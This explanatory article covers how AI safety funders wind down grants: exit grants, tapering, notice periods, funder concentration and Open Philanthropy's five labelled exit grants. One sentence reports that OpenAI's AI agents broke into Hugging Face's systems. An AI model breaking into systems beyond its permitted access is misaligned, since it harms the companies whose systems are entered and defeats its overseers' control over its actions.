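# How AI safety funders wind down support for organizations and projects

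## What does it mean for an AI safety funder to wind down support?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work happens inside AI companies, universities and governments. Small nonprofits and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend on grants because they sell little or nothing. Most of these grants last a year or two, so funders must repeatedly decide whether to continue their support. Winding down support covers what a funder does once it has decided to stop, or probably will, including what it tells the grantee, how early it does so, and how much more money it sends.

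### From application to expiry

Suppose a group of five researchers spends $50,000 a month and asks a funder for $1.2 million, enough for two years. The first steps can be quick. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals in autumn 2026, was about how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Its first form took under an hour, and applicants could expect a final decision within eight weeks. The funder then investigates, the two sides sign an agreement, the money arrives and the group reports on its work.

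The agreement also specifies the type of funding. General support, also called unrestricted or core funding, is money that an organization may spend as it judges best. In a large recent example from outside AI safety, 163 American community nonprofits are sharing $50 million in unrestricted grants, an average of a little over $300,000 each, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). A project grant pays for one stated piece of work and usually has an end date. The Astralis call, for example, offers project grants, mostly between $100,000 and $2 million.

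Eighteen months in, the imaginary group has $300,000 left. That gives it six months of runway, which is how long an organization can operate on the money it has and expects to receive. The funder must now decide whether to renew its support. Bridgespan's *How do I decide whether or not to continue funding?* (2016), a short guide for philanthropists, lists three options: renew, exit with transitional support, or exit without it. Transitional support can take two forms, so the funder has four options in all.

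Renewal means a new grant, perhaps a bigger one. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, is an example of a grantee that grew with renewed support. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars.

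Tapered funding falls to zero in planned steps. The imaginary group might receive $37,500 a month for six months, $25,000 a month for the next six, and $12,500 a month for the last six, or $450,000 in all. An exit grant is a final grant, announced as such, that gives the grantee time to find other money, shrink or close. The imaginary group might receive a single payment of $300,000. Older foundations call this a tie-off grant and often spread it over several years. The remaining possibility is a lapse, in which the grant expires, the funder gives nothing more, and the group runs out of money in month 24.

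The notice period is the time between when a funder tells a grantee that support will end and when the last payment runs out. If a 24-month grant won't be renewed, a grantee told in month 18 has six months' notice, while one told in month 23 has only one month, even though both receive the same amount of money. Funders can therefore make the ending somewhat better for grantees without spending more, by deciding earlier.

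The notice a group needs depends on how long it takes to find another funder. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of grants, estimates that charitable grant applications take more than six months to process on average. The platform's own timetable is meant to be faster. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a funding round every three months, with applications closing two months before the recommendations come out and donors paying within two months of locking in their decisions. Even so, an applicant who just misses a deadline could wait about seven months for money. Six months' notice gives the imaginary group time for roughly one attempt. For urgent cases, donors can give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants, which the next round repays if it funds the same project.

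### Who pays for AI safety at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. The $157 million went out in over 200 grants. If those grants run for the usual year or two, most will come up for renewal in 2026 and 2027.

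The figures below count only AI safety money where the funder separates it from other giving. The figures for Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic in 2026 are rough estimates from public statements. Some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly for Good Ventures | about $400M | about $1B |
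| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | over $60M | about $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none for AI safety | about $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | about $30M | about $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for one donor, Jaan Tallinn | $34M, of which $29M for AI | $20–40M, all causes |
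| Lightcone Commons | Platform shared by several donors | not yet open | $15–25M in the first round |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small grants from pooled donations | not yet open | about $1M to start with |

Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2025. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names most of them, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* breaks down that year's $34.33 million. The Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its closure in the second half of 2026. It typically makes grants below $150,000 to early-stage people and projects, which is smaller than many institutional funders offer.

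Governments also fund AI safety. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Such a programme has a budget and a timetable from the start, so its teams know roughly when the funding should end, though the agency can change course before then.

### When one donor stands behind the budget

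Losing a funder is more serious for an organization that depends heavily on it, mainly because the organization's reserves run out sooner. After a funder leaves, an organization's runway is its reserves divided by the monthly gap between its spending and its remaining income. Suppose a group has $300,000 in reserve and keeps spending $50,000 a month. If the departing funder paid 20 percent of the budget, the gap is $10,000 a month and the reserve lasts 30 months. If it paid 90 percent, the gap is $45,000 and the reserve lasts less than seven months.

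The field as a whole also depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which accounted for roughly 70 percent of publicly traceable AI safety funding in 2025 and a little over half of what funders expected to give in 2026. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, through Good Ventures. Coefficient raised over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the year before, but Good Ventures still provided about four fifths of the total.

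Counting funders can also overstate how many donors there are. In the tentative list that Habryka published for the first round of Lightcone Commons, Tallinn was listed for $10 million, on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz for about $5 million. Together, that is around three fifths of the total. An organization with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons has three funders but, for the most part, two sources of money. Donors to Lightcone Commons may also withdraw before they lock in a round.

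A large funder's exit also affects what other funders believe about a grantee. Coefficient's staff see private information about their grantees, so an outsider may reasonably take its exit as a bad sign, though an unreliable one. In spring 2026, some grantees had room for more money but fell below Coefficient's bar for an additional dollar. Others had good records and were waiting for renewal only because no grantmaker had time to investigate them, so a lapse in their funding could be mistaken for a negative judgment.

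Some funders push grantees to rely on more than one funder. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, which began in 2025. A donor promises to match outside donations at a set rate, such as two dollars for one, up to a limit, so the grantee gets the full amount only if it finds other supporters.

The staff and shareholders of AI companies may provide much bigger relief. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic did so in November 2026. If even a small part of the money goes to AI safety, a grantee that loses one donor will have many more to ask.

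However, those new donors would have their wealth in the same few companies. Stan argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices, and gave the example of Redwood Research. This AI safety nonprofit has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Having ten donors who all hold AI shares protects a grantee if one of them changes their mind, but does little to protect it if those shares crash.

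Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people with knowledge of the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue would fall by around 80 percent within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case the older funders would have less to give, as would the newer ones. Another respondent was less worried, because safety funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled. That may be true for the field's goals, but organizations would still have salaries to pay during the months in which several funders withdrew together.

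An organization that campaigns against AI companies may not be able to replace a lost funder with a donor who works at one of them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many AI safety donors come, has grown too close to these companies.

### Why funders stop

Outsiders tend to assume that a funder ends support because of poor results, meaning that the work missed its aims or cost too much for what it achieved. In such cases the grantee usually has some warning, because it recorded the missed targets in its own reports, and a fair funder raises the problem while there is still time to fix it. The difficulty is telling a failure from a slow start. Coefficient Giving counts MATS among several grantees that became important but didn't seem so at first.

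Good work can also become obsolete when circumstances change. A law passes and the campaign for it has nothing left to do, or new AI models make a test too easy. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had trouble continuing its measurements in early 2026 because the systems were solving nearly all its tasks, so it moved to harder ones. A capable team in this position can reasonably expect the funder to discuss new work with it before deciding to leave.

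A third group of reasons, changes in the funder's strategy or the donor's wishes, has little to do with the grantee. In 2026 Coefficient closed one of its open calls for AI proposals to free staff to recruit founders of new organizations. In *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, SFF planned to set aside $6–12 million for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, alongside a main round of $14–28 million. Donors' wishes can move far larger sums. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) attributed Good Ventures' faster spending on global health primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz's preferences. Their preferences also led Good Ventures to withdraw from several areas in 2024.

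Finally, the funder itself may close, as the Long-Term Future Fund is doing. Sometimes only the organization managing a fund closes. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, until it announced its own wind-down in June 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* came later, so the fund continued after its first manager left. A funder that chooses to close can plan a spend-down, the orderly distribution of its remaining money, but it has to pay for any promise to a grantee from that money because it will have no later budget to correct a mistake.

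The funder's reason for ending support matters for fairness because it affects whether the grantee could have seen the end coming. A group that has missed its targets for a year can prepare, but one that has met them all cannot prepare for a donor's change of mind, so it has a stronger claim to long notice and a final grant. It also needs a public statement that the exit is not a judgment on its work, which it can show to other funders. If the funder is leaving because of poor results, it cannot honestly make that statement and instead owes the grantee a frank explanation in private.

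For a first project grant, a funder has a strong argument that the end date is notice enough, since both sides signed for two years and money spent on easing the ending can't go to better work. The argument weakens with each renewal, because a funder that has renewed three times has given the grantee good reason to hire and sign leases in expectation of a fourth. Money was also less scarce than staff at Coefficient in 2026. Its AI teams warned that hiring one grantmaker too few would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. A funder in that position is mainly short of the staff time a careful exit requires, to decide early and explain why.

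## How do exit grants and tapered funding work?

A funder that wants to do more than let a grant lapse must decide how much to give and over what period, how early to tell the grantee, what the money may pay for, when to send it, and what other help to offer. A hypothetical example shows how much each choice matters. An organization spends $2.0 million a year, of which the departing funder provides $1.2 million and other donors provide $0.8 million, and it holds $0.5 million in reserve. If the grant lapses and spending doesn't change, the organization runs a deficit of $100,000 a month and its reserve lasts five months.

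### How much, and for how long

The simplest exit grant repeats the old funding for one more year. For the imaginary organization, that $1.2 million would close the gap for 12 months and the reserve would close it for another five, for a total of 17 months. Coefficient Giving has made exit grants in AI safety, but foundations in other fields have written far more about how they design them. In *210 Goodbyes* (2018), Norris drew on about 210 final grants from work as a foundation officer and consultant, and reported that a last grant worth about 18 months of earlier funding had worked well for several funders. The imaginary organization would then receive $1.8 million, enough for 23 months with its reserve. Open Society Foundations also offered up to 18 months of support when it restructured in 2021, and expected to spend $400 million on these tie-off grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's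 *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2023).

A fixed multiple of past funding does not reflect how much a grantee depends on the funder. One Open Society grantee, the Legal Action Center, received only about 5 percent of its budget from the foundation, compared with 60 percent for the imaginary organization. To account for such differences, the Skillman Foundation in Detroit analyzed how its exit from one of its funding areas would affect grantees of different sizes and kinds. It then reduced its support in steps over three years and gave more to the small and grassroots groups that stood to lose most, as Laila Bell of the foundation told Grantmakers In Health in 2026.

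How an exit goes also depends on what the funder led people to expect. For *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, which predates the Inside Philanthropy article of the same title, Kibbe (2017) interviewed 19 people from foundations, grantees and consultancies about more than a dozen exits. Exits were hardest when the funder had played a central role, had given on a large scale, or left sooner than grantees expected. In one case, a foundation's board had approved an initiative for five years, but its staff believed it would last ten. The board declined to renew it, and only two of the ten grantees could continue the work as planned. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, where Kibbe worked, published an excerpt under the same title (2018). It includes a scale on which a funder's responsibility for a good exit rises with how central its role is, how much it gives and how many years it has given.

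The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, turned similar ideas into a procedure. In 2015 its president, Julia Stasch, dropped several major programs, including housing and conservation, and had staff work out principles for ending support. They settled on four approaches, and the choice among them depended partly on how badly an exit would disrupt the grantee and partly on the type and length of its past support. *Ending*, an internal MacArthur guide, gives the usual timings.

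MacArthur winds down support in four ways. The first is to end it, typically with about a year's notice. The foundation reserves this for work that won't face "catastrophic disruption", and Stasch expected it to apply mostly to early-stage work and grants for specific proposals. Grantees with a longer relationship get an exit phase, with tie-off grants over two or three years in an amount the foundation sets after consulting them. Long-running initiatives whose results the foundation wants to last get a legacy phase, which usually takes two to five years and can cost more than the foundation was spending before. The fourth is a capstone, a final time-limited project within an exit or legacy phase. In Mexico, for instance, MacArthur funded a final effort to secure a place for midwifery in national health policy.

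The imaginary organization would clearly need an exit phase, because it stands to lose 60 percent of its budget and has five months of reserves. MacArthur's test is sensible because it requires staff to look at each grantee's finances before they choose how to end the funding. However, the accounts of how it worked come from MacArthur and Stasch, so they are better evidence of what the foundation intended than of what grantees experienced.

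MacArthur has since tried to avoid false expectations. The foundation's *Changing with the World Around Us* describes programs that had time limits from the outset, four of which were due to close one by one between 2023 and 2026. Kibbe's interviewees generally found planned endings of this kind easier, though far from simple.

### When to tell the grantee

Early notice can give a grantee as much time as a large exit grant. Suppose the funder tells the imaginary organization a year before the last scheduled payment that it won't renew the grant. The organization still has 12 months of normal funding and five months of reserves, so it has 17 months from the day it hears. It would also have 17 months if the funder waited until the last payment to tell it and announced a $1.2 million exit grant then. If the funder gave both the year's notice and the exit grant, the organization would have 29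 months.

The Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder, combines the two. A member of its Global Development and Population Program who had taken part in many conversations about ending support wrote on the foundation's site that a funder owes a grantee plenty of lead time, acknowledgment of what it has contributed, and an extremely clear message that the grant won't be renewed. The program's practice was to give a final grant of at least one year. The writer thought it kinder to be blunt than to leave a little room for hope, though doing so is tempting, and then to put the decision in writing so that the grantee can show it to others and plan around it.

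Hewlett's staff guidance, *Seven Habits of Excellent Work with Grantees* (Louie and Twersky, 2020), tries to give notice even earlier. It includes a model email for program officers to send right after making a grant. The email states when the grant ends, when to begin talking about renewal and when the grantee can expect an answer. Sending it takes a few minutes and commits the funder to a minimum notice period before anyone knows whether it will renew.

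The amount of notice a grantee needs depends on its relationship with the funder. One funder Kibbe interviewed thought eight months could be enough for a two-year project. Norris advised starting the conversation about ending support at least one year, and preferably two, before the funding ends. Two years' notice may be impossible in AI safety, where many grants last no longer than that. The closest a funder can come is to say, when making a two-year grant, that it will be the last.

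Funders also have a reason to wait before giving notice, since news that comes too early causes needless stress, but news that comes too late leaves no time to plan. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, who work on learning and evaluation at three philanthropies, including Skillman, call this an unresolved tension in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026). It summarizes their earlier *When Shift Happens* (2025), which used existing literature, focus groups and interviews to draw up seven elements of a responsible exit. Kibbe's grantees preferred to hear early, even while the funder was still deciding. Their view deserves more weight than the funder's, because they suffer most of the harm from either mistake.

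Funders may also give less notice than they think. In *Foundation Exits*, a study for the Johnson Center for Philanthropy, Behrens and Gordillo (2019) surveyed members of Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and nonprofits. Only 17 of 134 foundations and 26 of 273 nonprofits completed the survey. Of these, 15 foundations had ended support and 18 nonprofits had lost it. The foundations most often reported giving two to three years' notice, while the nonprofits were more likely to report receiving a year or less. In follow-up interviews, three of the four foundations said they had given at least a year's notice, but both nonprofits said they had received less than three months.

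The survey couldn't match foundations with their own grantees, so the two sides may have been describing different exits. But the same exit could also produce both answers. A foundation might count from the day it announced a change of strategy, while a grantee might count from the day someone told it plainly that its own funding would stop. The person at the grantee who heard the news may also have left. Norris advised funders to get the grantee's written acknowledgment that a grant is the last, partly because fundraising staff often change jobs.

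MacArthur left Mexico in 2020. Its staff met or called 80 organizations before the public announcement, according to *Heading for the Exit?* (Bissell, Jarvis and Christel, 2021); Bissell had run the Mexico office. Grantees found the news hard to believe, so staff kept repeating it and asked other donors to mention the coming exit openly too. Inside Philanthropy also covered the exit in *How MacArthur Wound Down Its Funding in Mexico After 36 Years*.

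### What the money may pay for

The foundations largely agree that a last grant should be as flexible as possible. Kibbe found that the final grants were generous and flexible in the cases where both sides were most satisfied. One foundation in the Johnson Center interviews sometimes switches a grantee from project money to general support for its last grant. Flexibility helps because an organization that is losing most of its income may need to pay for severance, legal advice or a merger, which an ordinary project budget doesn't cover.

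Some funders and grantees in the survey said that general support is the hardest kind of money to replace, and one nonprofit employee was frustrated to receive it as a last grant for that reason. That is a good argument for giving the grantee more time, but a weak one for restricting the money, because a project grant of the same size would cover fewer of the organization's needs and would also run out.

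A stronger objection is that grantees may spend flexible money on their regular work and neglect to prepare for the funder's departure. Skillman addressed this by adding a separate sum for strengthening the organization, such as through planning, communications or fundraising, and letting each grantee decide how to use it. Bell reported that grantees felt this gave them permission to spend money on themselves. This sum came on top of the exit money, though, and a funder with a fixed budget would have to take it out of the main grant.

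Hiring fundraisers with a final grant is an especially tempting mistake. If the imaginary organization spends $0.3 million of its $1.2 million exit grant on new fundraisers, its runway falls from 17 months to 14 unless they bring in money during that time. Norris warned that fundraisers can take three to five years to raise more than they cost, and that final grants to hire them fail fairly often. Kibbe's interviewees had similar trouble with fundraising consultants. One said that none of the organizations the foundation supported had success with theirs.

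Norris also advised against making the final grant a contribution to a building. Permits and fundraising can delay construction until after the funder has left, and a new building often raises an organization's running costs permanently.

### Lump sum or taper?

Now suppose the funder spreads the same $1.2 million over two years, with $0.8 million in the first and $0.4 million in the second, in equal monthly payments within each year. The organization keeps spending $2.0 million a year. In the first year its income is $1.6 million, so it takes $0.4 million from the reserve and has $0.1 million left. In the second year its income is $1.2 million, so the shortfall is $0.8 million, or about $67,000 a month. The remaining $0.1 million covers that for six weeks, and the organization runs out of money after 13.5 months.

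That is 3.5 months sooner than with the one-year exit grant, because the funder still has $350,000 of the grant left to pay when the organization fails. That money would have covered the original gap for 3.5 months. If the funder paid each year's share in advance, the organization would get $400,000 at month 12 and last the full 17 months.

The taper also costs nothing if the organization cuts its spending quickly enough. The table compares unchanged spending with an immediate cut to $1.6 million a year.

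| What the funder does | Runway at $2.0M a year | Runway at $1.6M a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the grant lapse | 5 months | 7.5 months |
| Gives $1.2M over one year | 17 months | 25.5 months |
| Tapers $1.2M over two years, paid monthly | 13.5 months | 25.5 months |

These figures assume that the organization can spend its last dollar, but a responsible board stops earlier to keep enough to pay what the organization owes. If an orderly closure costs $200,000 and spending stays at $2.0 million, the board has to start closing after three months with a lapse, 15 months with the exit grant and nine months with the taper. At nine months, the funder would still hold half of the tapered money, so the agreement should state whether a grantee that closes can receive the rest early.

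The example supports the general claim that an unrestricted lump sum is at least as good for a grantee as a taper of equal total. An organization that receives $1.2 million at the start can set aside $0.4 million for the second year and copy the taper exactly. It will also earn about $40,000 in interest at 4 percent. It can also do things the taper rules out, such as keeping its whole team for a year while it looks for another funder. The taper would have to be about a quarter larger, $1.0 million and then $0.5 million, to leave 17 months at unchanged spending.

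The claim depends on the grantee saving the money, which the taper's defenders reasonably doubt. A director with $1.2 million in the bank and a full program of work will find it hard to lay anyone off, and may put off every decision until the money is nearly gone. Under a taper, the shortfall starts in the first month, while it is still small. This can prompt the director to make cuts earlier, but an organization that ignores the falling payments runs out of money sooner than it would have with the lump sum.

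Tapering a grant, with a smaller payment each year, also makes it clearer to the grantee's staff and other donors that funding is ending. A last grant as large as the previous ones looks very much like a renewal, whatever the funder writes in the letter. Norris found that a good proportion of grantees kept asking about new proposals even after the funder had told them plainly that there would be none.

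The third advantage, control, mainly benefits the funder. If the organization closes in the first year or finds a rich new donor, the funder can send the second year's money elsewhere. This is a risk for the grantee, because the funder might also change its mind or run short of money. Control helps the grantee only if it makes the funder willing to promise more in total, and the example suggests the grantee should ask for about 25 percent more.

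A funder can get much of the discipline of a taper without the delay by paying everything at the start and agreeing with the grantee on a budget that falls over two years. The grantee's board then reviews the budget each quarter. Norris's pattern comes close to this, since the funder usually worked out a plan with the grantee during the previous grant, then paid the last grant in full on signing. The lump sum protects the grantee against surprises, and having a plan makes delay less of a risk. A taper is probably safer for a grantee that has poor financial controls or has ignored earlier warnings.

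Foundations use both forms. In the Johnson Center survey, about half of the foundations that made multi-year exit grants reduced them each year, but only one of the four that Behrens and Gordillo interviewed did so. The funders in Kibbe's study recommended reducing support gradually over several years where possible, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical scientists, has a two-year phase-down. None of these sources compared similar grantees that received the same total in different ways, so funders have to choose using arithmetic and judgment.

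### Help other than money

Organizations struggle to build up fundraising in their last funded year, so the departing funder may help more by finding donors itself. One of Kibbe's interviewees had more success bringing new donors to the work than training grantees to find them. Five foundations in the Johnson Center survey had helped grantees look for money, four of them through personal introductions. The two that discussed this in interviews said it was difficult and didn't always succeed. The funders Kibbe interviewed advised starting well before the exit.

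Introductions also raise a question of fairness. If a program officer recommends only three of ten grantees, other donors may infer that the officer thinks less of the other seven. Norris advised funders to decide beforehand how they will choose which grantees to introduce, so that they can explain the choice to those left out. One defensible basis is financial risk. A funder in the collaborative that Bissell and colleagues describe surveyed the finances of all the grantees it was leaving and brought those most at risk to the attention of other funders.

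A few large AI safety funders already know most of the established organizations, so a plain explanation of the exit may help a grantee more than an introduction to other funders. Bissell and colleagues reported a fear among foundation staff that another funder's exit would lead their own leaders to question the same work.

Matching offers are another common form of help. Candid's *The Effective Exit*, a guide for grantmakers, says they can work well in the right situation. Suppose the imaginary organization's funder gives $0.8 million outright and offers the other $0.4 million as a one-for-one match. If the organization raises $0.4 million, it has 21 months of funding. If it raises nothing, it has 13 months, four fewer than if the funder had given the full $1.2 million outright. But with the full grant, raising $0.4 million from new donors would also give it 21 months. The match helps only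 if it attracts donors who wouldn't have given otherwise. If it doesn't, it leaves the grantees that most need the money with less of it.

A funder's exit can also end matching money from other funders, because some grantees use one funder's grant to qualify for another's match. If $0.2 million of the imaginary organization's other income depended on such a match, the yearly gap would grow to $1.4 million and the reserve would last just over four months. Bissell and colleagues suggested that funders who require matching money allow a grace period after another donor leaves.

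Finally, a funder can pay for a published account of what the grantee achieved. At one large foundation, staff could propose a "transition supplement" to help grantees within a year of finishing their projects write up and share their results. It made about 25 such grants a year at first, according to Candid's *Maximizing the Impact of a Grant*. A foundation in Kibbe's study instead helped a group of departing grantees with press releases and other material for raising money. For a research organization, funding a write-up is probably better value, because other researchers can use the results even if the organization closes.

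### Two sides of the same exits

Nearly everyone who has written on the subject advises funders to give flexible money and to speak early and clearly, but these writers are less independent than they look. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which was spending down its own money, employed Kibbe, had Norris as a consultant and commissioned the Johnson Center survey. Kibbe also found some interviewees through other people's recommendations and promised all interviewees confidentiality, which encouraged candor but prevents anyone from checking their stories. Norris's figure of 210 final grants is an estimate from a brainstorming session, and the essay doesn't include the number of grantees that survived.

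The Johnson Center survey is the only one of these sources with figures from both sides, and they differ widely on most questions.

| Statement about the exit | Foundations that agreed | Nonprofits that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| It included work to strengthen grantees | 64% | 6% |
| The grant agreement mentioned it | 53% | 6% |
| The foundation had a well-developed plan | 100% | 39% |
| Grantees had depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
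| The foundation was open about the process | 47% | 72% |

Only 14 or 15 foundations and 18 nonprofits answered, so one response changes a figure by six or seven percentage points. Behrens and Gordillo also warned that the foundations most willing to talk may be those that had thought hard about exits, and the nonprofits most willing may be those with a grievance, which would exaggerate the differences. In the last row of the table, though, the nonprofits described the foundations more favorably than the foundations described themselves, which is some evidence against this explanation.

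Nearly 70 percent of the nonprofits said they had not depended on the foundation, yet almost 80 percent said its exit had hurt their work, and over 60 percent cut back or ended programs. These answers can both be true because an organization with many donors can survive without one of them but still lose the program that donor paid for. A funder that looks only at the whole budget can therefore underestimate the harm.

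Grantees' praise should also be treated with caution. In the Grantmakers In Health interview, Vazquez recalled asking a grantee for an example of an exit that went well or badly. The grantee named Vazquez's own foundation, Omidyar Network, and praised its generous ramp-down funding and early communication. The praise may well have been sincere, but few organizations would tell a funder's employee that the funder had behaved badly. Norris recommended that a third party conduct such interviews, and Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of its exit. The foundation Porticus commissioned an outside review of 15 exits, most of which came earlier than planned because its strategy changed. That review, Triple Line's *Learning to Leave Well*, drew on interviews with partners and staff and on six detailed case studies.

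The largest gap in this evidence is what happens after funders leave. Bissell and colleagues had not seen any funder return one, two or five years after leaving a field to measure the effects, and Vazquez made a similar complaint in 2026. A basic check would be cheap, at least in the United States, where most nonprofits file public accounts each year. A foundation could list all its final grants, with the size, length and form of each, and look up which recipients were still operating three years later and on what budget.

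## How has the largest AI safety funder ended support?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has ended support for AI safety work in two ways that outsiders can trace. Since 2023 it has labeled at least five grants in AI safety and related education as exit grants. In June 2024 its main donor, Good Ventures, withdrew from several topics at once. The exact sums of the exit grants are public, with almost no explanation. The withdrawal led to a long public argument, but there was never an official list of what had lost support.

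### Five exit grants

The largest exit grant went to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that published a widely signed one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in May 2023. That October, it received $1,866,559 in unrestricted general support, meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, received $423,500 in July 2024 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*.

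The other three recipients teach young people. Open Philanthropy funded them as part of its effort to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. FABRIC, based in Czechia, organizes rationality camps. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC general support 2024* lists its exit grant as $582,000 for about a year. SPARC, a two-week summer program in quantitative reasoning for talented high school students, got $180,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support*. Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship for young people interested in research careers. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* lists its final grant as $916,374 over two years.

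| Grantee | Date of exit grant | Amount | Intended length | Earlier support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | about one year | grant in April 2023 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | not stated | grant in June 2023 |
| SPARC | August 2024 | $180,000 | not stated | $700,000 over two years from 2022 |
| FABRIC | 2024 | $582,000 | about one year | $1,436,000 over two years, and a grant in February 2024 |
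| Non-Trivial | April 2025 | $916,374 | two years | about $1.26M in October 2023 |

Foundations in other fields have often made final grants worth about 18 months of earlier funding, but the three education programs got less. FABRIC had received $718,000 a year through an earlier Open Philanthropy grant, *FABRIC general support*, so its exit grant was worth just under ten months of funding at that rate. The exit grant may have covered fewer months than that, because FABRIC had also received $500,000 over two years through *FABRIC rationality camp programs*, and Open Philanthropy gave $4,715,000 to the European Summer Program on Rationality, a closely related camp.

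SPARC had been getting $350,000 a year from a 2022 Open Philanthropy grant made through SPARC's parent organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The exit grant was worth about six months of that funding, an awkward amount for a program that runs once a summer. Non-Trivial did better relative to its earlier funding. Open Philanthropy first gave it about $1.0 million in general support, then about $1.26 million for its fellowship. If the second grant covered the 18 months before the exit grant, the exit grant was worth 13 months at the same rate, though Non-Trivial has to make it last 24.

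Raising all three to 18 months would have cost about $1.2 million more. By 2026 that was a small sum for this funder, whose largest AI safety grant was $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient wrote that it expected a new grantmaker to move over $30 million in the first year, or about $1.2 million every two weeks. Money was tighter in 2024, but probably not tight enough to explain a six-month exit grant for a summer school.

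Open Philanthropy's grant to CAIS was for "one year of operational support," which could mean that $1.87 million, or about $155,000 a month, would pay all of CAIS's operating costs for a year. It could also mean that the grant replaced only Open Philanthropy's usual share, in which case CAIS needed its other donors to keep giving. CAIS had received its previous grant only six months before, so Open Philanthropy either changed its mind quickly or already expected to end its support when it made the earlier grant.

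CAIS kept operating after its exit grant ended. In January 2025, 15 months after the award, it and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of AI systems' knowledge. FAI also continued, and in August 2025 it took on Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan. FAI had other support too, including $189,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Both organizations might have survived if their funding had simply lapsed, so their survival is weak evidence that exit grants work.

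FABRIC had more trouble replacing the money. In 2025 it received up to $85,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC*, but $75,000 of that was a pledge to match other donations. Even the full amount was only 15 percent of the exit grant. Non-Trivial's two years run until about April 2027, so it is too early to judge how that exit went.

### The missing reasons

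Open Philanthropy's public grant pages gave no reason for any of the five exits. It used to explain more. In an older case, it gave a $150,000 exit grant to Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, after a two-year grant of $300,000. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* preserves the explanation that Open Philanthropy had spent less time on science policy than it expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group properly, so it made a last grant while the group looked for other money. The page named the staff member responsible, and the grantee's staff reviewed it before publication.

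Future of Research could show that page to any other funder as proof that it hadn't failed. CFAR also once had detailed public entries. Its staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about a $375,000 grant, and in another entry Open Philanthropy wrote that it would judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programs improved participants' careers. An outsider could compare that standard with what happened later. But FABRIC's exit takes up three sentences, none of which would help another donor decide whether to fund FABRIC.

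A funder has a reasonable case for never explaining why it ends support, because if it did so only when the reason flattered the grantee, people would soon read a missing explanation as criticism. But this policy leaves grantees that did nothing wrong with no evidence that they weren't at fault. A better compromise would be to publish a short reason whenever the exit follows from the funder's own plans and the grantee agrees. An unexplained exit would still look somewhat bad, but grantees that had done nothing wrong would no longer have to face that suspicion.

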